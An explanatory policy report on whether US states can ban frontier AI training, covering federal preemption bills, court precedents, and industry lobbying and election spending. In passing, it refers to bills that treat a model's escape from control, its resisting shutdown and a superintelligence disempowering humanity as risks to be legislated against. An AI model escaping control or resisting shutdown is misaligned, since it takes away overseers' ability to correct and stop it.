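To displace state AI rules, Congress must pass a law that places duties on private companies or gives them rights. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting, because it gave orders to state legislatures instead of regulating private conduct. The requirement is easy to meet, since the Court has treated the airline clause, which also begins by telling states what they may not do, as giving airlines a right to be free of state rules.

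### California's nuclear plants and Virginia's uranium

The Supreme Court has twice upheld a state ban on something that federal law promoted. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 partly to get private companies to build such plants, and a federal commission licensed them. Two utilities sued, and in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983) all nine justices sided with California.

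The outcome depended on the state's purpose. The justices held that the federal government controlled almost all nuclear safety regulation, but that states still decided whether they needed a power plant and whether it was worth the cost. California argued that nuclear waste was an economic problem because a plant with nowhere to send spent fuel might run out of storage and have to close, leaving its customers to pay. The justices accepted this explanation and saw little point in looking for a hidden motive, since a state that wanted to stop nuclear plants could always refuse them on economic grounds. They also found that Congress had not meant to promote nuclear power regardless of other concerns.

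But the majority added that a moratorium based on safety would fall "squarely within the prohibited field". Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens disagreed with that part and thought a state could refuse nuclear plants on safety grounds. California's pause remained in force long after the case because the United States never opened a permanent disposal site for the plants' waste.

Virginia has banned uranium mining since the 1980s. Federal law regulates the milling of uranium ore and the radioactive waste it leaves, but not mining on private land. A company that wanted to mine the country's largest known deposit, on private land, argued that the state's legislators had really been afraid of the waste. The company lost *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) by six votes to three, and the justices split into three groups of three over the state's purpose.

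- Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh thought judges should not search for legislators' motives. Two states could pass identical laws and get opposite results because of what somebody had said in a debate.
- Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan upheld the ban without joining that general criticism. Virginia had regulated mining, which Congress left to the states, while California's law had concerned the building of nuclear plants, which Congress regulates.
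- John Roberts, Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito dissented. They thought a state could not regulate one activity as a way to control the safety of another that Congress had reserved for federal regulators.

For now, Franklin can say openly that it is banning training to prevent a catastrophe, because Congress has not reserved AI safety for the federal government. A clear safety purpose also helps the state under the dormant Commerce Clause, since it makes the ban look less like protection for local business. But if Congress later put a federal agency in charge of AI safety, developers could cite that purpose against the ban. The ban might then have been easier to defend if the legislature had based it on concerns about electricity instead.

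*Virginia Uranium* is more useful for defending a data center moratorium than a training ban. Building a data center comes before training, as mining comes before uranium processing, and states have long controlled land, water and power supply. If a federal AI law left those subjects alone, the reasoning of six justices would protect a moratorium even if its supporters mainly feared superintelligence. A training ban regulates the activity that a federal AI safety law would cover, so it could not rely on Ginsburg's distinction between that activity and the steps before it.

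### Five attempts at a preemption clause

| Proposal | What states could no longer do | Would Franklin's training ban survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, House version, 2025 | Enforce laws that regulate AI models or systems, for ten years | No, except perhaps its criminal penalties |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Have or enforce laws aimed at the development of a model, for three years | No |
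| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Place new duties on developers about catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, with no end date | Probably, if the ban is unconditional |
| Anthropic draft, published October 2026 | Regulate much the same three subjects, or suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe | Probably not |
| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Keep rules in the three subjects that protect people less than the federal ones | Very probably |

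The ten-year moratorium was Section 43201(c) of a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Hung (2026), discussing a local ordinance in Portland, points out that the moratorium would have left no room for local decisions, which goes further than displacing conflicting rules. The version that the House passed exempted provisions with criminal penalties, so Franklin could perhaps have prosecuted managers while its $50 million civil penalty was suspended.

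Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, which a state could have escaped by refusing the money. States could still have passed AI laws, but according to a Senate Commerce Committee document, they were unlikely to do so if they could not enforce them. The document listed laws that directly regulate AI development among those the moratorium would block. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. By November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defense bill, according to Alvarez (2025) in a report for the Center for American Progress.

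In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a narrower limit on state laws. Its framework would bar states from regulating AI development but let local authorities decide where data centers go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Franklin would then lose its training ban, but a town could still refuse to allow a data center where the training would take place.

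The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, came close to the White House's request. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes the main provision, under which no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. This would have blocked a state training ban for three years. The draft spared laws on what happens at or after a model's deployment, so a release ban had a reasonable chance of surviving.

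Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the text did not distinguish this from preemption, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes. In exchange, large developers would have had federal duties, including twice-yearly reviews by outside organizations. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), those duties would also have lapsed after three years.

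The draft would have regulated only frontier developers above a revenue threshold, a limit that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the draft's differences from the state laws. But the draft's preemption clause covered every AI model, so a developer below the threshold could have trained an enormous model free of both the main federal duties and Franklin's ban.

### Why a flat ban might survive the FRONTIER Act

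In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Trahan's office named the laws it had in mind as California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315.

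Section 9(b) does not appear to cover Franklin's ban, which forbids training but does not require a developer to disclose, audit or report anything. The auditing category does include any requirement to get approval before training, if the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. Franklin could therefore forbid a training run outright but could not allow it on condition that an independent expert approved the safety plan. It would be odd for Congress to forbid the milder law and allow the harsher one, so a developer would ask the court to read the act in a way that avoids this result.

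The developer would also point to another clause, which preserves state rules on the use of AI only if they place no substantive obligations on developers about training or release. That clause does not itself forbid any state law, but it suggests that the sponsors thought states should not regulate model development.

The developer's other argument would be that the state ban conflicts with federal law. Section 8 of the bill lets the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90, though the secretary can renew it on new findings. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully breaks an order can go to prison for ten years. The bill also defines acceptable risk by weighing a model's dangers against its benefits. A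 developer could say that Congress had chosen brief, targeted halts, and that a permanent state ban on all large training runs would interfere with that choice.

Franklin has a better reply than California had in the nuclear case. A federal commission licensed each nuclear plant as safe enough to build. Nobody would license a training run under the FRONTIER Act, so the secretary's failure to stop a run would not be a finding that it is safe. Section 8 is the "exclusive means" of halting a model for imminent catastrophic risk, but that limit applies only to federal officials, and the section does not mention the states.

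The bill has other weaknesses as a replacement for state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that preemption would begin at once and never expire, although the outside reviewers meant to check developers' safety work would take years to establish. Developers would also have a year after enactment to publish federal safety frameworks, so California might lose the power to enforce its existing requirements months before the federal ones began. It is also unclear whether the word "new" covers laws already on the books. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, says it would override new state laws, but the sponsors' summary names three laws that states have already enacted.

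On the other hand, the bill covers some companies that face only light duties under the state laws. Its heavier duties apply to companies with at least $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years, while the state laws reserve theirs for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill's emergency power is also stronger than any power in those laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants Congress to replace improvised federal action against AI companies with a statutory process, and Section 8 would give developers a hearing and a way to go to court.

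### Anthropic's draft and Trahan's revision

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, would give the federal government less power than the FRONTIER Act would and take more power from the states. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model only if the model posed a near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape from control would cause casualties or damage above the levels in California's SB-53. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model and would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports.

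A separate clause poses the greatest threat to a training ban. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, from the newsletter thezvi, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode reads the clause as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model's development, release or internal use to prevent an imminent catastrophe. If he is right, Franklin's stated purpose could again decide the case, because a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe would be the easiest kind to displace.

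The clause could affect a real case. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, eight states have sued OpenAI. They want a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and from creating self-improving models until it can ensure that those models share human values. Such an order would amount to a training ban on one company, and on Calvin's reading, Anthropic's draft might make it unenforceable. The states would have a better chance under the FRONTIER Act if they relied on generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, because that bill preserves such laws.

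Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the company would revise the preemption wording to make it clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Neither power would let a state forbid training. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the draft was reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and pointed out that the draft's limits on federal power make more sense if a president might use that power against a company he disliked.

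Trahan, by contrast, released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act on November 19 that turns its preemption clause into a floor, so a state law that protects people more than the federal one would survive. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A training ban would be in a strong position under this version, because it is hard to argue that Congress wanted the same rule everywhere when the statute lets states go further. A developer could still argue that a ban is a different policy rather than a more protective form of disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which state laws are more protective. Courts would decide unless the final text gives that job to an agency.

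### A federal ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) would create two federal prohibitions, one permanent and one temporary. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

The permanent ban would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that someone could easily modify to match human performance in this way would also count. Some models already on sale arguably meet the first part of this definition, which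 is far broader than the one in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. A developer prosecuted under the ban could raise the same vagueness defense as one prosecuted under a state ban on superintelligence.

The temporary ban is easier to apply. It would suspend work on systems above 10^25 operations until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had written rules for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill sets prison terms of up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that normally means the government dissolves the business.

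The federal limit is a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in Franklin's ban and in the state disclosure laws. Four thousand chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach the federal limit in about ten weeks. The lower limit would cover many more developers than the few that train the largest models, and they would be harder to find by looking for enormous buildings.

The sponsors' summary does not mention state law. Without a preemption clause, Franklin's ban would not conflict with the bill during the pause, because a developer could obey both by not training. A conflict would arise later, once the new agency began to approve models, if it judged a training run safe and Franklin still called it too dangerous. The developer could then rely on the nuclear case, where the justices treated safety as a federal decision. Supporters of state bans should therefore want the bill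 to include a clause protecting stricter state laws.

### Whom a federal ban binds

A federal training ban would apply in every state, so a developer could not escape it by moving from Franklin to Texas. The dormant Commerce Clause would not limit it, because that doctrine restrains states, not Congress. Federal prosecutors could bring a manager from any state to trial without asking a governor, and the government could collect penalties wherever the company had property. Congress could also cover public universities and Pentagon contractors, which a state might be unable to regulate. Congress would have to decide whether to exempt military work, because a ban without an exemption would restrict the government's projects too.

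The ban could also apply to Americans overseas. Congress can regulate what US citizens do in other countries if it makes that intention clear, so an American engineer who joined a laboratory in Singapore might still be prosecuted.

Foreign developers are harder to bind. Congress could bar a Chinese laboratory from the American market and order websites in the United States to stop hosting its model weights. It could even outlaw the laboratory's training in China, but American officials could not close the data center, and the people who ran it could avoid arrest by staying out of countries that would extradite them.

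Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls. An export control binds the companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment. It can keep a foreign laboratory from buying hardware, but it can't make the laboratory stop using what it has. This would be a particular problem with a limit of 10^25 operations, which a laboratory could exceed with only a few thousand good chips. Other governments would have to enforce a ban on their own developers, and they would have little reason to unless they could check that American companies were obeying it too.

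### One national rule or many

Supporters of preemption mostly cite cost and consistency. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. At a December 1 panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that states may define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most.

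CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than nine-tenths of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but hardly any state law restricts frontier training, so neither number is very relevant to a training ban.

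A better argument for a national rule is that the danger is national, so Franklin's ban cannot protect Franklin from a model trained in Texas. Representative Doug Fiefia of Utah, who opposes broad preemption, accepts part of this. On the same panel he said that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Campaigners for state training bans cannot accept this division of authority, because catastrophic risk is their whole reason for wanting a ban.

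They reply that a national danger calls for national protection, which an empty federal rule would not provide. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected similarly to the June draft. MacKenzie reports in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that Carson said the draft turned the present floor on state laws into a federal ceiling.

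On June 16, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) wrote to Congress to demand that it take preemption out of the Obernolte–Trahan plan. They warned that a freeze would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Their letter is good evidence of bipartisan resistance to preemption, but not of support for training bans, which none of their legislatures has passed.

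Fiefia made the point about speed again in December, when he called three years "a lifetime in AI". Keith reports this as a criticism of a three-year clause in the FRONTIER Act. That clause was in the June draft. The bill introduced in July has no end date, so Fiefia's objection applies even more strongly to that version.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed a compromise on the same panel. Congress would adopt the strongest protections that states have already written, and courts would settle direct conflicts as they usually do. This would suit disclosure rules, since Congress could make the strictest state deadline national, but it would not settle the argument about training bans, because Congress would still have to decide whether to copy the first state that passed one.

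### After the November elections

Republicans control Congress until January 3, 2027, so they still have a few weeks to attach preemption to a must-pass bill, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Democrats. All current bills die when the new Congress begins, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on that bill in the two months after its introduction in July and referral to a House committee.

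Democrats will then control both chambers and can refuse to vote on a ceiling. Axios expected in June that a Democratic House would work from the party's own AI plan instead of Trahan's agreement with Obernolte, which may help explain why she has moved toward a floor. But President Trump could veto a floor, and he would almost certainly veto a federal ban. Unless one side gives way, Congress probably won't pass a preemption law before 2029, leaving states with the power to ban training.

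## How has the AI industry fought and shaped state restrictions?

AI companies and their trade groups have lobbied against most state limits on frontier developers, and the strictest, the release bans in California and New York, did not survive. The industry's influence is hard to measure, because both governors had doubts of their own. Similar lobbying failed in Connecticut, where the governor had helped write the bill. No state has come close to passing a training ban, so the industry has not yet had to fight one.

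### The request to veto SB-1047

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against California's SB-1047 in 2024, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. OpenAI (2024) objected in an August 21 letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that only the federal government should regulate them. He thought federal agencies were better equipped to handle biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce experts. He would have left subjects such as deepfakes and hiring bias to the states. Under that division, a state could pass a use ban but not a training or release ban.

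Wiener had already made concessions the week before, removing criminal liability, adding protection for smaller open-source developers and dropping a planned state agency for frontier models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Anthropic had said it would support the bill if some of these changes were made, and later gave the amended version tentative support. The other large companies did not change their position.

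On August 15, eight members of Congress from California asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. OpenAI cited their request in the letter it sent six days later. The members objected that the bill focused on extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks while neglecting harms such as misinformation and job losses. Wiener told The New Republic that members of Congress had never lobbied against any of his other state bills.

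Newsom's veto followed the members' letter requesting it, but this is weak evidence for the magazine's conclusion that the letter "worked". His stated reasons overlapped only partly with the industry's. He objected to selecting models by their size, while OpenAI objected to any state regulation of frontier models. He signed SB-53 a year later, which shows that he did not accept OpenAI's view.

Lobbyists had some success with that law too. Wiener softened it after they complained about early drafts, according to the San Francisco Public Press. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI asked him to treat the company as compliant because it had signed a voluntary European Union code.

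### How the RAISE Act changed

After failing to stop the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, the industry groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network pressed Governor Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Alphabet and Meta focused their lobbying spending in the state on bills of this kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The American Prospect reports that a group aligned with Andreessen Horowitz sent text messages urging New Yorkers to oppose the act.

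Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, made the more modest request that New York adopt California's framework. Its president, Julie Samuels, said companies were already implementing that framework, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

In December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the act's whole text with language almost identical to SB-53's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused, and the act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise, as MultiState explains. The final act lost its release ban but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is stricter than California's. Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and welcomed an act "largely" aligned with California's.

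The close match between Tech:NYC's request and Hochul's draft makes industry influence more plausible here than in California. But Hochul had other reasons to copy SB-53. According to Andrews of the privacy association IAPP, she said she wanted a common benchmark for the leading technology states while the federal government did nothing. News of her proposal also came out on the day President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws, and copying a text that another large state had already adopted may have looked safer. Campaign money doesn't show whether industry swayed her, because supporters and opponents of the act both held fundraisers for her.

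### Money for elections

Both sides have also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with the candidates they support. The largest on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 and says it supports candidates who want a "consistent national regulatory framework" for AI (Leading the Future, 2025).

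Federal filings show that a few people provide most of Leading the Future's money. The group and its affiliates raised $50.8 million in 2025, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 the group raised another $25 million, all from the two men and their firm, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. The group itself announced a higher total, $140 million by April, probably because it included pledges.

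*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta set up its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state efforts to regulate AI. Committees that work only on state races usually report to state agencies, so federal totals miss some of the spending that matters most for state bans. For example, Leading the Future sent $3 million to a state committee in Florida in early 2026. It spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor but endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

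Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the main group on the other side, Public First, to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Many news organizations assumed the first gift would pay for election advertising, until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden this. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence any candidate's election to federal, state or local office.

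Education is hard to distinguish from campaigning, though. Public First Action ran an advertisement that praised a New Jersey congressman and told voters to call him about AI safeguards, but did not ask them to vote for him.

Anthropic's chief executive and employees gave money that could go directly to campaigning. The Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that Dario Amodei donated $1 million of his own money to a super PAC linked to Public First, and that several employees together gave $2.15 million in one quarter. According to federal data in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Anthropic employees had also given more than $880,000 directly to candidates by the end of March, while OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000. Many of the largest OpenAI donors appear to work on AI safety, so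 their views may differ from Brockman's.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that an affiliate of Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that safety-oriented groups spent $19 million supporting him, including $15 million from Public First. On June 23 he lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

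The companies' direct part in the race was smaller than the phrase "proxy war" suggests. Anthropic's corporate gifts could not be used in the race, and Brockman gave his own money. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are independent of the political groups, although OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped to conceive Leading the Future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

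Bores's defeat is also poor evidence that industry money can decide an election. Observers expected Lasher to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million in support of him. The industry didn't get a friendlier candidate, either. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a data center moratorium. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him.

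Leading the Future may have aimed the attack mainly at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the group wanted to show legislators what happens if they push for AI regulation without the industry's input. A state legislator who can't expect $19 million in support might well take that seriously. But the campaign also cost Leading the Future a planned second gift of $25 million, which Brockman dropped after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

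In the November elections, 41 of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, and two other races had not been called when NDTV Profit published its count. The group had spent at least $54 million. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its power, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats.

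One of its most expensive general election efforts failed. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that committees in or close to its network spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The winners Public First backed included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

NDTV Profit argues that even modest access to members of Congress is valuable because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. Such access would help the industry stop a federal ban on AI development, but it would not secure preemption of state laws, which requires Congress to pass a bill. If Congress does nothing, states remain free to legislate.

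### Warnings about leaving

Companies can also warn that they will take their products or investment elsewhere. In the letter on SB-1047, Kwon predicted that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He also quoted a congresswoman's warning that companies might "simply not release models in California". An unnamed person told Bloomberg that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation.

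Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were. Moving its headquarters would therefore not have helped OpenAI much. Keeping a model out of California might have helped, but the company would have lost a very large market. Supporters of a release ban may not be troubled by a threat to withhold models, since the ban is meant to keep dangerous models off the market.

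The warning that companies will invest elsewhere is more credible when a state restricts construction, because a company can build data centers in another state and keep its New York customers. When Hochul paused permits for large data centers in July 2026, Samuels said that twelve months was "far too long" and would encourage companies to move their investments elsewhere, according to WXXI News. A union of plumbers and pipefitters also objected, because its members would lose construction work.

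### The case for one national rule

The industry's most sympathetic argument is that differing state laws burden small firms. NetChoice (2026) points out that states define the same terms differently and set different duties and penalties. A large company can pay lawyers to track fifty sets of rules, but a startup that sells hiring software may have to check every state's definitions and notices when it can afford only one engineer. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) complained that even within a single bill, Connecticut's SB 5, the definition of an AI system changed from section to section.

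This is a good reason to make state rules on everyday AI products more alike, but a weak objection to a training ban with a high compute threshold, which would rarely cover a small firm. Small businesses also disagree with one another. The Hartford Business Journal reported that 18 owners asked Connecticut's House speaker in 2025 to hold a vote on an earlier AI bill because they thought clear rules in neighboring states gave competitors an advantage.

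Trade groups also argue that the whole country would gain from a single rule. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates how much the federal government would save by 2035. Trevor Wagener, the group's chief economist, adds together two amounts:

- **$39 billion in cheaper contracts.** Wagener starts from a finding that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. He assumes that preemption would raise AI use among federal contractors by 20%, which gives an overall gain of 3%. He then takes 3% of the $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on professional services in ten years.
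- **$561 billion in extra tax.** The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, estimates that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, or about $660 billion a year. The government normally collects 17.3% of national income, so it would receive an extra $114 billion in 2035 and $561 billion over the decade.

Wagener's tax calculation is seriously flawed because it credits preemption with everything Penn Wharton estimated AI would add to the economy, as though AI would add nothing if states kept their laws. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the extra tax would be about $56 billion and the total about $95 billion. The true share could be smaller or larger, because Wagener does not measure how much existing state laws have slowed the use of AI.

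Wagener calls his estimate conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast was the lowest of the four he considered. But he attributes all of the forecast benefits to one law, and using a low forecast does not make that assumption cautious. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the savings at no more than $269 billion. The increase came entirely from the tax calculation, in which he changed how he projected AI's effect on the economy. Neither version estimates the cost of a training ban, which might reduce growth by delaying better models.

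### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut's SB 5 passed despite organized opposition. It regulates companion chatbots, AI in hiring and children's social media feeds. It also requires frontier developers to set up procedures for employees to report catastrophic risks, but it does not ban AI training or release.

In April 2026, CTA asked legislators to amend the bill and to see how the laws in California and New York worked before adding another. NetChoice requested a veto on May 6, arguing that some provisions violated free speech and that terms such as "manipulative technique" were too vague. CCIA requested a veto the next day. Both groups had already opposed the bill before a legislative committee in March.

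By then they had almost no chance. The House had passed SB 5 by 131 votes to 17, and Governor Ned Lamont's spokesperson had already said the governor looked forward to signing it, according to Freshfields' *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws* (2026). Lamont signed it that month.

The governor's support seems to have mattered more than the number of votes. In 2025 Connecticut's Senate passed an AI bill 32 to 4, but it died after Governor Lamont threatened a veto. In 2026 the Senate passed SB 5 by the same margin. This time Lamont had developed the bill with the attorney general and Senator James Maroney, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026), so the trade groups were in effect asking him to veto his own bill. It included proposals he wanted, such as social media protections for children.

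| Law or bill | What industry opponents wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California SB-1047 | A veto, with frontier models left to federal regulation | Newsom vetoed it, then signed a milder state law |
| California SB-53 | Fewer constraints on developers | Wiener softened it and Newsom signed it |
| New York RAISE Act | Rejection, or California's text | Hochul signed it on condition that legislators rewrite it along California's lines |
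| Connecticut SB 5 | Amendments or a delay, then a veto | Lamont signed it |

### Where the companies disagree

The largest companies and investors do not share one position.

| Group | State laws on frontier developers | Federal preemption | A slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade groups (CCIA, CTA, NetChoice) | Oppose them or ask states to wait | Support it | CCIA wants faster adoption of AI |
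| Andreessen Horowitz | Wants states to punish harmful uses instead | Supports it | Funds a group that favors rapid development |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB-1047 | Wants federal regulation only | Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's call for pacing |
| Meta | Lobbied against SB-1047 and funds a group that opposes state rules | Lobbies for it, according to Calvin | No clear company position, though its AI chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* |
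| Anthropic | Supports transparency laws | Accepts it in exchange for a strong federal law | Wants developers to slow down |

OpenAI supports pacing AI development but opposes state regulation of frontier models. These positions are consistent if Altman expects companies or the federal government to arrange the slowdown, but they give states no part in it.

Anthropic disagrees most with the other companies. In its July statement, it wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should have a way to "slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That power would amount to a release ban. Competitors object that such rules would slow American developers and help China, according to the Hindustan Times.

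But Anthropic has not asked for each state to have this power. Its October draft for Congress would let a federal court halt a dangerous model and would override some state laws. Campaigners for a state release ban can quote the company's warnings about risk, but they can't assume its lobbyists will support the ban. None of the five groups in the table appears to support a state training ban.

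## Would a state ban slow AI development or move it?

A training ban in one state would probably move most of that work to other states and stop only a small part of it. Developers would also lose time, perhaps a few weeks if they had suitable chips elsewhere and a year or more if they had to build data centers. A ban on selling a model is harder to escape, because a company can't move its customers to another state.

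A developer can respond to a ban by giving up the forbidden work, doing it elsewhere, or following the state's rule everywhere. Pause campaigners would gain the most if developers followed the rule everywhere, because one state's ban would then slow AI development across the whole country.

### Where developers have their chips and staff

The largest training sites are not in the states with frontier AI laws. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks big data centers through satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

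Builders plan many more data centers in states without such laws. The Energy Mag's *Mapping Out America’s AI Data Center Boom* (2026) counts 336 planned projects in Texas, 203 in Virginia and 68 in Ohio. Many of these will never train a frontier model, but the count is a rough guide to where builders expect to find land and power.

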